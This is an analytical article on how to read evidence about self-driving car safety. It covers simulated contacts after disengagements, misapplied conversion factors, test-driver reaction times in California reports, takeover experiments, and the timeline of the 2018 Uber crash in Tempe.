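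A bigger gap in the calculation is the 272 failures that the system detected. None of the 13 contacts came from them, and Google may never have replayed them, since the 2016 report describes the simulator only as a way to evaluate takeovers by drivers. It's also unclear what a replay should assume, because without a driver, a car that detects a broken wire has to stop safely by itself. Waymo's cars had a second computer for this by 2020, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, but a 2015 test car could rely on its driver.

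The formula shows how much this matters. Seven of Google's nine crashes in the period happened without a takeover just beforehand, according to Dixit and colleagues' list. Adding those to the 13 simulated contacts gives 20, and the total then depends on what we assume about the 272:

| Assumed chance of contact in the 272 system-detected failures | Contacts they add | Total contacts | Contacts per 100,000 miles without a driver |
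|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 14 | 34 | 7.9 |
| 19%, the same as for the 69 takeovers | 51 | 71 | 17 |

The actual rate with drivers in the cars was 2.1 per 100,000 miles. The often-quoted figure of one contact per 33,000 miles covers only the 13 simulated contacts, so it doesn't estimate how often Google's cars would have crashed on their own.

### Waymo's study of 6.1 million miles

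Schwall and colleagues published much fuller results five years later. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with test drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. The study also includes 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. It lists every contact, however light, including a pedestrian walking into a stopped car.

There were 20 actual contacts, and 27 more takeovers ended in contact only in simulation. In two of the actual contacts, the driver had taken over but the vehicles still touched, and the replay showed a worse impact without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted those two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

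| Type of contact | Actual, no injury expected | Simulated, no injury expected | Actual, minor injury possible | Simulated, minor injury possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 11 | 1 | 3 (2 with airbag) | 1 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 0 | 4 | 1 (1 with airbag) | 10 (4 with airbag) |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1 with airbag) |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
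| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the car | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **16** | **4 (3 with airbag)** | **13 (5 with airbag)** |

"Minor injury possible" means at least a 10% chance of a minor or worse injury. The airbag could be in any of the vehicles involved. No contact reached the two higher severity classes. Schwall and colleagues note that 6.1 million miles is too little driving to estimate how often such crashes would happen.

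Fourteen of the 18 actual contacts were rear-end collisions, while 23 of the 29 simulated ones were sideswipes or involved crossing or turning vehicles. As in California, test drivers could do little about vehicles approaching from behind, but they often avoided ones that pulled out ahead. Counting only the actual crashes would therefore have missed most of the danger at junctions.

Schwall and colleagues emphasise that other road users broke rules or made mistakes in nearly all the contacts, including the eight most severe. In the worst one, an oncoming vehicle turned left across the car's path, and the simulated car braked but slowed by only 12 mph before the impact. But in 27 of the 29 simulated contacts, the test driver had avoided any contact in reality. So even when another road user made a mistake, an alert professional whose only task was to watch the road could usually avoid the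 collision.

Apart from one contact in driverless operation, the cars had 19 contacts with a driver behind the wheel. If the simulations are right, they would have had 46 without the drivers' takeovers, so the drivers prevented nearly 60% of contacts.

There was one simulated contact per 210,000 miles, a rate about 6.4 times lower than in Google's first report (95% interval 3.3 to 12). Chance doesn't explain that gap. Better software probably explains some of it, but the roads and cars were also different, and Waymo had probably changed its simulator.

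### How far to trust the simulator

Drivers react at different speeds, but Waymo's models gave a single response to each situation, which can distort the count of contacts. Suppose that in each of 100 takeovers there was a 5% chance that the driver behind would have been looking away and hit the car. We should expect five contacts, but a model in which that driver always reacts normally would show none. The count can also be too high if the model always predicts contact in situations that people sometimes escape. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest giving each replay a probability of contact. Waymo's 2016 report had already described a simulator that could create thousands of variations on one event, which could be used to estimate these probabilities.

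The choice of model matters most when the outcome depends on how someone reacts. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017) replayed 34 real rear-end crashes to see how many a collision warning or automatic braking would have prevented. The estimate for the warning, which works only if the driver responds, varied greatly with the choice of driver model, while the estimate for automatic braking varied little. By the same reasoning, a replay in which the car hits a lorry that has run a stop sign is probably more dependable than one that depends on whether a following driver brakes in time.

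A more recent test shows how large the effect can be. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 scenes in which an automated vehicle departs from its recorded route. They kept its path the same each time and changed only the model controlling the other vehicles. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, they caused an average of 0.98 contacts per scene. The average was 0.14 with the best model and 0.62 with the worst learned model.

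Zhang and colleagues chose scenes that would force a reaction, so the differences they found would be smaller in a typical set of takeovers. Their more worrying result is that simulated traffic can look realistic without reacting realistically to the automated vehicle. One model reproduced recorded driving more closely than another but caused four times as many contacts when the automated vehicle did something new. A company that checks its simulator only against recorded traffic could miss this problem.

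The simulator also has to produce images of the road from places where the real car never was. *RECAST* (2026) reports that the same driving software had different safety results depending on how the simulator drew the surrounding vehicles. Waymo's replays last only seconds, which limits how far the simulated car can stray from the recorded view. In a longer simulation, some of the failures may come from the images rather than the software.

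Outsiders can't rerun Waymo's replays, which would require its logs, driving software and proprietary behaviour models. They can check the totals and read descriptions of the contacts, with diagrams of the worst ones. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* refers to an internal process for ensuring that simulations are credible. This justifies some confidence, but less than published results would. The 2026 studies tested other simulators, so they don't provide such results for Waymo's.

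A company could publish a fairly simple check of its simulator. It would choose moments when nobody took over, hide the next few seconds of the recording from the simulator, and compare the simulator's predictions with what the car and everyone around it did. This would test ordinary reactions well but include few emergencies.

Driverless operation allows a more direct check because no driver can take over to prevent the predicted contacts. At the rate implied by the Phoenix simulations, 65,000 driverless miles should produce about half a contact. One occurred, when another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. That agrees with the prediction, but a single contact is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 12,000 miles to one per 2.6 million. Waymo also chose the end of the period to include that collision.

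### Why there is no standard conversion factor

Simulating every takeover is a lot of work, and outsiders can't do it at all. One shortcut is to multiply a published disengagement rate by a typical chance of a crash. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) do this for Waymo in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. They start from one disengagement per 60,000 miles in 2023 and assume that 2% to 8% of disengagements would have ended in a collision. Dividing 60,000 by 0.08 and by 0.02 gives one potential accident per 750,000 to 3 million miles. They conclude that this is better than the human rate of 2.1 crashes per million miles, or one per 476,000.

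Chen and colleagues start from a wrong figure for Waymo in 2023, 119 disengagements over 7,139,492 autonomous miles. All the companies testing in California that year drove a combined total of only 5,801,069 miles with a test driver, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* reports 212 disengagements for Waymo, or one per 17,311 miles, and The Robot Report gives the same rate. Chen and colleagues may have mistakenly used the distance from a Waymo crash study they also cite, which covered 7.14 million miles without a driver.

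With the correct rate, the same method gives one potential accident per 216,000 to 866,000 miles. The human figure falls inside that range, so the comparison no longer favours Waymo.

Chen and colleagues attribute the 2% to 8% range to industry estimates based on a Waymo safety report, but they don't give the number of takeovers behind it. They say the range applies to "critical" disengagements but use it for all of them. Multiplying disengagements by any percentage also leaves out crashes that weren't preceded by a takeover, which included most of the rear-end collisions in Phoenix.

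In Google's first report, 13 of 341 disengagements (3.8%) had simulated contacts. That percentage is consistent with the range mainly because the total includes 272 system-detected failures, none of which had a simulated contact. Among the 69 takeovers for safe operation, the share was 19%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 30%. In Phoenix, the share was below 0.1% because Schwall and colleagues counted every time anyone switched off the automated mode, including routine occasions. Since there were 29 contacts, that share implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles.

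Applied to Waymo's 2023 rate in California, these percentages give wildly different answers:

| Share of disengagements assumed to end in contact | Where the share comes from | Implied miles per contact |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | Google's takeovers for safe operation, 2014–15 | 92,000 |
| 8% | Chen and colleagues' upper figure | 216,000 |
| 3.8% | All of Google's reported disengagements, 2014–15 | 454,000 |
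| 2% | Chen and colleagues' lower figure | 866,000 |
| Under 0.1% | Every disengagement in Phoenix, 2019 | over 17 million |

The share of takeovers that prevented a crash in one fleet can't simply be applied to another, because it depends on how many harmless takeovers are counted. If a company tells its drivers to be more cautious, the share falls even though the car hasn't changed. Apple's broad count for 2018 was one disengagement every 1.1 miles. Applying Google's share of 3.8% to that count would imply that Apple's drivers had to prevent a crash every 29 miles.

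A factor can also go out of date within the same fleet. Between Google's first and second reports, its rate of system-detected failures fell by 89%, from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles, while its rate of takeovers for safe operation fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13. Most of the fourfold improvement in its disengagement rate therefore came from system-detected failures, which had produced no simulated contacts. Applying 3.8% to all 124 disengagements in the second report predicts about 5 contacts, while applying 19% to the roughly 80 takeovers for safe operation predicts about 15. The second report's description of the simulator doesn't include a count of simulated contacts, so it doesn't show which prediction was closer.

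A company that wants a conversion factor has to estimate one for each type of takeover from its own recent data. It could replay a random sample of takeovers in simulation rather than all of them, but the sample would have to be large. If 5 of 100 replays ended in contact, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 1.6% to 11%. If 50 of 1,000 did, the interval would run from about 3.7% to 6.5%. Neither interval accounts for error in the simulator.

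## Reading the driver reaction times in the reports

Whether a takeover prevents a crash depends partly on how quickly the driver acts. California's reports for 2015 to 2017 contained some evidence on reaction times, because companies had to state how long their test drivers took to respond to an alert. The averages were short. *Self-driving cars aren't ready yet* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) gave an average of 0.84 seconds for Google's first report. Under the rule, this average could apply only to disengagements in which the car alerted the driver, though a reader could easily assume that it applied to all 341 of Google's disengagements, because the article gave it after that total.

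### What the clock timed

The recorded reaction time runs from the car's alert until the driver assumes manual control. It leaves out any delay before the software detects the failure and any delay before the car responds to the driver's steering or braking. The rule also didn't define when a driver has assumed control, so one company could have stopped timing when the driver touched the wheel and another when the automated mode switched off.

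The alert in Waymo's cars was a distinct sound and visual signal for the driver to take over immediately. According to Waymo's 2016 report, the main triggers were a lost connection between the main and backup driving systems, odd readings from the acceleration and position sensors, and anomalies in the monitoring of steering and braking. A computer can detect faults like these, but it may not detect that it has misread a traffic light. Waymo considered the timing requirement relevant only to failures that the system had detected, and its list gives no reaction time for the other takeovers.

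This gap is serious because all 13 contacts in Google's simulations came from takeovers that the drivers started themselves, which had no reaction time to report under the rule. The averages therefore don't show how quickly drivers noticed the dangers that would have led to a collision. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the time a driver has to act includes the time needed to detect the problem. They blame the two Waymo crashes they describe on the driver having too little time left after detecting the problem.

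Some recorded times are also too short to be responses to an alert. Waymo's list includes a time of 0.1 seconds from May 2016. Even someone waiting with a finger on a button usually takes longer than that to respond to a sound, so the driver had probably started to take over before the alert. Such times lower the average without showing that drivers respond quickly to alerts.

### Why California dropped the requirement

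The California DMV's draft rules of March 2017 kept the requirement to report reaction times for vehicles with a driver on board, as its marked-up *Autonomous Vehicles Modified Regulatory Text* shows. The department deleted the requirement that October. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017) explains that the time "may be difficult to measure when the disengagement was initiated by the driver". The amended rule took effect on 1 April 2018, according to the California Code of Regulations, so the reports for 2017, due in January 2018, were the last that had to include reaction times.

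The DMV's reason is correct but doesn't justify removing the whole field. Reaction time can't be measured from an alert when the driver takes over without one, but the department could have required the time only for automatic disengagements, which is how Waymo already interpreted the rule. The industry doesn't seem to have pressed for the change. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* summarises the comments it received in spring 2017 on disengagement reporting, which include complaints about paperwork and misleading press coverage but none about reaction times.

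### What the companies reported

Dixit and colleagues analysed the driver reaction times from the first round of reports. They used only the times from Google and Mercedes-Benz, because the other companies that reported times gave upper bounds such as "< 1 sec". The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the times spread around the mean.

| First round of reports | Google | Mercedes-Benz |
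|---|---|---|
| Reaction times for system failures | 165 | 487 |
| Mean | 0.83 seconds | 0.84 seconds |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 seconds | 0.90 seconds |
| Autonomous miles | 424,332 | 1,739 |
| Share of all companies' autonomous miles | 92% | 0.4% |

Mercedes-Benz supplied 75% of these reaction times but drove 0.4% of the miles, using two cars. Any result from the pooled times therefore mostly reflects the drivers of those two cars, who may have been few.

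The two companies' mean reaction times agree to within about a tenth of a second, even allowing for chance, though Mercedes-Benz's standard deviation was 70% larger. Dixit and colleagues call the two distributions very similar because a statistical test found no difference between the means, but a test of means can't detect a difference in spread.

Google reported 272 failures that the system detected, but the analysis by Dixit and colleagues includes at most 191 of Google's reaction times, counting all 26 times listed under other causes as Google's. At least 81 failures therefore have no reaction time in the analysis. If the missing responses were unusually slow, for example because slow takeovers were harder to time, the true average would be higher.

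The abstract of the study by Dixit and colleagues mentions differences in reaction time by type of disengagement and type of road, but they found none of these differences statistically significant. Mean times ranged from 0.67 seconds for construction zones (only 5 cases) to 0.93 seconds for other road users (only 11). For system failures, the mean was 0.83 seconds on streets and 1.00 on highways, but only 13 of the 652 failures were on highways.

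Banerjee and colleagues used the first two rounds of reports, included more companies, and found an average reaction time of 0.85 seconds. Much of the data is the same as in the earlier analysis, so this result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. Where a company gave a range, they also used its upper end, so an entry of "less than one second" counted as one second.

Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours. Banerjee and colleagues suspected a mistake but couldn't confirm it. Their average can't include this entry, although they describe it as covering all manufacturers. Four hours is 14,400 seconds, which would add about 2.7 seconds to the average even if divided among all 5,328 disengagements in their data. Among Volkswagen's own 260 disengagements, it would raise an average of 0.85 seconds to 56 seconds. The median, or middle value, would hardly change, so it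 better summarizes data with extreme values like this one.

Waymo's report for 2016 gave an average reaction time of 0.90 seconds, 0.07 seconds longer than in Google's report for the year before. This doesn't show that its drivers had become slower. System-detected failures had become much rarer, so the alerts may have been of different kinds. There were also only about 45 alerts, and if reaction times varied as much as in the first report, chance could easily produce a rise of that size.

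### How often drivers were slow

An average of 0.8 seconds can include some very slow responses, which are the most likely to end in a crash. The best way to find out how common they were is to count them in the original reports. With only the published mean and standard deviation, we have to assume a shape for the distribution to estimate their frequency.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a more sensible choice here than a bell curve for the times themselves. It has no negative values and has a long tail of slow responses, whereas a bell curve based on Mercedes-Benz's figures would put about 18% of the times below zero. Banerjee and colleagues also found a long tail, which they fitted with an exponential-Weibull distribution.

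If m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the times, the logarithms have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ given by

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

For Google, σ² is ln(1 + 0.53²/0.83²), or 0.342, so σ is 0.585 and μ is −0.357. The logarithm of 2 seconds is 0.693, which is 1.80 standard deviations above μ. About 3.6% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The slowest 1% begins 2.326 standard deviations above μ, at e^(−0.357 + 2.326 × 0.585), or 2.7 seconds. The same steps give the figures for Mercedes-Benz:

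| Lognormal estimate | Google | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.70 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| Share of responses over 2 seconds | 4% | 8% |
| The slowest 1% take longer than | 2.7 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

On these estimates, Mercedes-Benz's drivers typically reacted faster than Google's but were twice as likely to take more than two seconds. The mean reaction times differ by only a hundredth of a second, so they don't show either difference.

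Converting the times to distances shows why the slow responses matter:

| Time from alert to manual control | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 seconds (Google's mean) | 30 feet (9 m) | 79 feet (24 m) |
| 2 seconds | 73 feet (22 m) | 191 feet (58 m) |
| 2.7 seconds (slowest 1%, Google) | 99 feet (30 m) | 257 feet (78 m) |
| 4.4 seconds (slowest 1%, Mercedes-Benz) | 161 feet (49 m) | 419 feet (128 m) |

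These are the distances travelled before the driver has control, and they don't include braking distance. They assume that the car keeps its speed after the alert, so they would be too long for a car that starts to brake by itself. The figures for 65 mph also use reaction times from city streets, and the reports contain very few cases from fast roads.

The percentages depend heavily on the lognormal assumption. Without it, the mean and standard deviation are consistent with between 0 and 17% of Google's responses taking more than two seconds, and between 0 and 38% of Mercedes-Benz's. A few extreme cases could also have inflated Mercedes-Benz's standard deviation. Banerjee and colleagues plotted the company's times on an axis that runs to about 20 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for Waymo. A single 15-second response would account for about half the variance of Mercedes-Benz's 487 times,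 and without that response the standard deviation would be 0.63 seconds instead of 0.90. In that case, moderately slow responses would be rarer than the table suggests, but one driver would have taken 15 seconds to take control after an alert.

### The comparison with ordinary braking

Dixit and colleagues found their average reaction time "remarkably close" to the 0.82 seconds that drivers took to brake in an earlier experiment with test vehicles. In that experiment, people driving their own cars took about 0.27 seconds longer. Banerjee and colleagues added the two figures to get 1.09 seconds for an ordinary driver, and concluded that people supervising automated vehicles need to be as alert as people driving normal cars. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (Dinges and Durisek, 2019) compared the times reported from 2015 through 2017 with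 results from braking experiments on car drivers and motorcyclists.

The similar averages are probably a coincidence, since they measure different intervals. A braking experiment usually measures the time from when a hazard or signal appears to when the driver presses the pedal. In the California reports, timing began after the car had detected the problem and alerted the driver, and ended when the driver took manual control, whether or not the driver had worked out what to do next. A driver could grab the wheel within 0.8 seconds and need another second to see why the car had disengaged.

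Even if the two times were comparable, they would show how quickly a group of drivers responded, not how alert a driver needs to be. The time available to respond depends on the car's speed and its distance from the hazard. These drivers were also unusual because companies paid them to watch the road and, according to Dixit and colleagues, Google's formal training included driving in simulated rain and around a traffic circle. Banerjee and colleagues caution that the times may not generalise to regular users.

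Dixit and colleagues suggest revisiting the reaction times in road design manuals, which come from experiments with manually driven vehicles. The California average would be a poor replacement because it does not account for slow drivers or the time it takes to notice a hazard, and road designers have to allow for both.

### Did drivers slow down because they trusted the cars?

Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as each company's total mileage grew, with a correlation of 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz. They suggest that drivers had come to trust the cars because the technology had improved and the drivers had grown comfortable with it. With a second year of data, Banerjee and colleagues found similar correlations, 0.19 and 0.11, and concluded that drivers become less alert as the system improves.

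This theory is plausible, but the correlations are weak. In the first study, mileage was associated with 2.6% of the variation in reaction times for Google and 1.5% for Mercedes-Benz (the squared correlations). When cumulative miles were one standard deviation higher, drivers responded about a tenth of a second more slowly, in which time a car at 25 mph travels roughly 4 feet.

Both correlations in the first study are statistically significant, but the test assumes that every takeover is independent. Companies reported mileage by month, so all the takeovers in a month share the same cumulative total, and Google's correlation depends on only fifteen monthly mileage values. One month with an unusual fault or a slow new driver could have a large effect on the correlation. A single extreme time, such as a 15-second response late in the period, could also account for 0.05 of Mercedes-Benz's correlation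 of 0.12.

A more basic problem is that the analysis uses a company's cumulative mileage to represent an individual driver's trust. Someone who joined Google's team in the last month of the data would have had little time to develop trust, but the analysis would pair that driver's responses with the highest mileage. The rule didn't require companies to identify drivers, so the reports can't be used to check whether any individual's reactions slowed.

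Cumulative mileage also rises with time, and a lot else may have changed over those months. New software may have removed the faults that were easiest to respond to, leaving more confusing ones. Companies may have hired less experienced drivers, or moved to routes where drivers needed to look around before taking over. Engineers may have changed the alert. Any of these changes could make responses slower even if drivers trusted the cars no more than before.

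Comparing the two companies gives a rough check on the theory. Mercedes-Benz's drivers got an alert about every four miles, while Google's cars detected a failure about once every 1,560 miles. If long stretches without an alert made drivers much slower, Google's average reaction time should have been much higher, but it was the same. On the lognormal estimates, Google's typical response was 0.13 seconds slower, so there may have been a small effect. The cars, alerts and drivers also differed, so this comparison can't rule the theory out.

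#### Manual takeovers and automatic ones

The second piece of evidence for the trust theory is that drivers took over more often in months when the system disengaged more often. Dixit and colleagues calculated the monthly rates of automatic and manual disengagements per mile and found a correlation of 0.73 between them, or 0.82 with cumulative rates. They attribute this mainly to trust, reasoning that drivers who have seen the system fail will be quicker to intervene.

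However, the two rates have the same denominator. When a company drives few miles in a month, both rates go up, even if the numbers of automatic and manual disengagements have nothing to do with each other. In this invented example, the two counts have a correlation of exactly zero:

| Month | Miles | Automatic | Manual | Automatic per 1,000 miles | Manual per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
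| 1 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 12 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 12 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 30 |

The correlation between the two rates is 0.99, entirely because the mileage varies.

The correlation also pools monthly data from two companies, and Mercedes-Benz's rates of both kinds of disengagement were more than 400 times Google's. Pooling the data would produce a positive correlation even if the two rates were unrelated within each company. Within a company, a faulty software release or a difficult new route could raise both rates in the same month, because the car would detect more problems and the drivers would see more mistakes.

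Google's manual disengagements are also a poor measure of trust. Google reported only takeovers that it judged necessary for safety, so if a nervous driver took over without good reason, the takeover would usually go unreported. Dixit and colleagues cite Google's 13 simulated collisions as further evidence for the role of trust, but a simpler explanation of those results is that the drivers took over because the car was about to make a mistake.

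The following year, Waymo's rate of takeovers for safe operation fell much less than its rate of system-detected failures. If automatic disengagements were a main cause of manual ones, both rates should have fallen sharply. But Waymo again reported only the takeovers it considered necessary, so this is stronger evidence against using the reported counts to measure trust than it is about trust itself.

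To test the theory properly, a company would need to record each driver's alerts, the miles since the last one, and where the driver was looking. It could then check whether the same person responds more slowly to the same kind of alert after a long stretch without one. Companies may have had these records, but California never asked for them. Most of what researchers know about inattentive drivers comes from experiments.

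## Judging whether a test driver will take over in time

Whether a test driver takes over in time depends on how long the whole takeover lasts and how much time the situation allows. The reaction times recorded in California cover only part of the takeover and don't measure the time available, so even an accurate average can't show whether drivers take over in time.

### The stages of a takeover

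*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a review that combined 129 experiments, describes the steps in a driver's response to a warning. The driver perceives the warning, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. The car then still has to slow down or move out of the way.

| Stage | What happens | Does the recorded reaction time cover it? |
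|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The driver perceives an alert or a hazard | Only from the alert onward |
| Understanding | The driver works out what is wrong | Only as far as it happens before manual control |
| Deciding | The driver chooses to brake, steer or wait | Only as far as it happens before manual control |
| Acting | The driver's hands and feet reach the controls and operate them | Usually, though the rule didn't define when control begins |
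| Regaining stable control | The car slows or steers clear and settles in its lane | No |

The stages can overlap or change order, since a driver may grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

### When 0.8 seconds is too slow and 3 seconds is enough

To avoid a crash, the driver has to get through all the stages before the car reaches the hazard:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + braking or steering < time available

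If the hazard is stationary, the time available is the distance to it divided by the car's speed. For braking, the last term on the left is v/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. A car that brakes steadily travels v²/(2a) before stopping, and would cover that distance in v/(2a) without braking.

Suppose a test car is travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) and can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The braking term is 17.9/14, or about 1.3 seconds. In the first case below, the software detects a stopped lorry late and alerts the driver when the car is 27 metres away. In the second, it alerts the driver 89 metres before a closed lane.

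| Seconds | Late alert | Early alert |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Driver's reaction, from noticing to braking | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Braking | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Time to spare | −0.6 | 0.7 |

The driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds, about the average in the California reports, hits the lorry at 27 mph, while the driver who takes 3 seconds stops with room to spare. At 65 mph the braking term rises to 2.1 seconds, so the slower driver would need 5.1 seconds in total and would not stop in time even with 5 seconds' warning.

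The calculation is different when the hazard is a moving car ahead. Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses the time to collision, the gap between the two cars divided by their closing speed. The paper shows that this time starts to rise only when the rear car is slowing relative to the front one by more than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. If the gap is 30 metres and is closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds, and it keeps falling until the relative deceleration exceeds 3.3 m/s². A light touch on the brake ends both the automated driving and the measured reaction time, but the danger is still increasing.

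### What experiments have measured

#### Average takeover times

Most experiments measure takeover time, the time from a takeover request or a hazard to the driver's first steering or braking. Some also count pressing a button. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds, more than three times the California figure. In the experiment with the longest average, participants had a 60-second countdown and didn't hurry.

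Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate a cause:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Looking at a hands-free visual task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
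| A request to take over instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A request with sound instead of a visual one only | 1.41 seconds faster (few studies) |

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, which complicates any judgment based on reaction times. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies in which drivers with 3 seconds available took an average of 1.14 seconds, while those with 7 seconds took 3.04. A company whose cars warn drivers late could therefore record faster reactions than one whose cars warn them early, even though its drivers would be in more danger.

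The averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation by two of the review's researchers, point out that individual times could be much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Times also varied more in groups with slower averages, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

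#### Takeovers without time pressure

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long people take to resume control when nothing is urgent, such as before a planned motorway exit. According to the engineering magazine Eureka, 26 people aged 20 to 52, driving a simulator at 70 mph with and without a distracting task, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and a car at that speed covers half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

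According to The Engineer, the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even people who had just practised sometimes took a long time. The study shows what drivers do when they feel free to choose their moment, not that they would have needed 25 seconds in an emergency. This is useful for deciding how early a car should announce a planned handover. Eriksson and Stanton warned against setting that interval from experiments on emergencies. It would be just as bad to use times from unhurried handovers to predict how quickly drivers would respond in an emergency.

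#### Quick responses that go wrong

*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò et al., 2019) reports a simulator study at San José State University in which 40 people had to take control when the automation failed. The study measured their response times and how far the car drifted from the centre of its lane after they took over, including on an S-shaped curve that the same people had also driven manually.

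Speed affected every measure, and drivers did better at 55 mph than at 65. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019), a summary from the study's publisher, adds that the oldest group, aged 55 and over, drifted least. More than three-quarters of the participants accelerated and steered instead of braking. Accelerating isn't always a mistake, since a driver may need to keep up with traffic. But a third of those who accelerated, roughly ten people, believed afterwards that they had braked.

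The response times counted steering, accelerating and braking alike, so someone who quickly pressed the wrong pedal could still record a fast time. Half of the participants reported that they hadn't seen the visual warning on the central console, although everyone was also given an audible warning. With 40 people spread over three age groups and two speeds, the age result in particular could easily be due to chance. A 2025 simulator experiment, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, treats reaction time as only one part of performance and separately assesses the quality of each takeover, using the driver's own rating and objective measures.

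#### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers using driver-assistance systems. They examined 6,206 of these in detail, excluding cases where the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median gap was 0.08 seconds, so it matters little here whether researchers measure reaction time to the driver's first input or to the moment the system disengages.

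A record that ends when the driver takes control leaves out the next few seconds, when the conflict often gets worse. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the following five seconds than at any point in the previous five. That share is high partly because these cases were chosen for a closing gap, but it was still 62.5% among all takeovers with usable measurements. In the closing cases, the median time to resolve the conflict was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

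### From volunteers to professional test drivers

Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car, and the typical participant was an ordinary driver. Professional test drivers differ from these volunteers in some ways that tend to shorten takeover times and in others that tend to lengthen them.

Many of the volunteers were reading or watching a film because the experiment was about cars that allow it, whereas a test driver's job is to watch the road. Experiments on systems that require constant attention are the closest match, and their average reaction time was 2.14 seconds instead of 2.80. Test drivers also have training and practice. One previous takeover made volunteers a second faster, so professionals may well be even faster.

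Volunteers in a simulator study know that something will probably happen before the session ends. A test driver may supervise for weeks without a serious failure, and no short experiment reproduces that. Volunteers also know that nobody can get hurt, which could make them either slower or more reckless.

For these reasons, times measured in a simulator shouldn't be used unadjusted in the time condition for a professional test driver. The direction of the main effects is more likely to carry over. A test driver holding a phone will probably be slower than one who isn't, and a warning sound will probably work better than a dashboard light.

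Direct evidence about trained test drivers comes mostly from company records, such as the California reaction times and Waymo's Phoenix simulations. The results are good, but they come only from takeovers that happened, so they don't measure how often drivers were looking away when nothing went wrong.

### The crash in Tempe

The greatest danger comes from failures that give the driver no alert. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and from video of the test driver. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

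| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other", with no predicted path into the car's lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", still with no predicted conflict | Looking down |
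| 1.5 | Classification changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automated mode switches off at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

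The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and relied on the test driver to act in a real emergency. The driver got no alert when the delay began.

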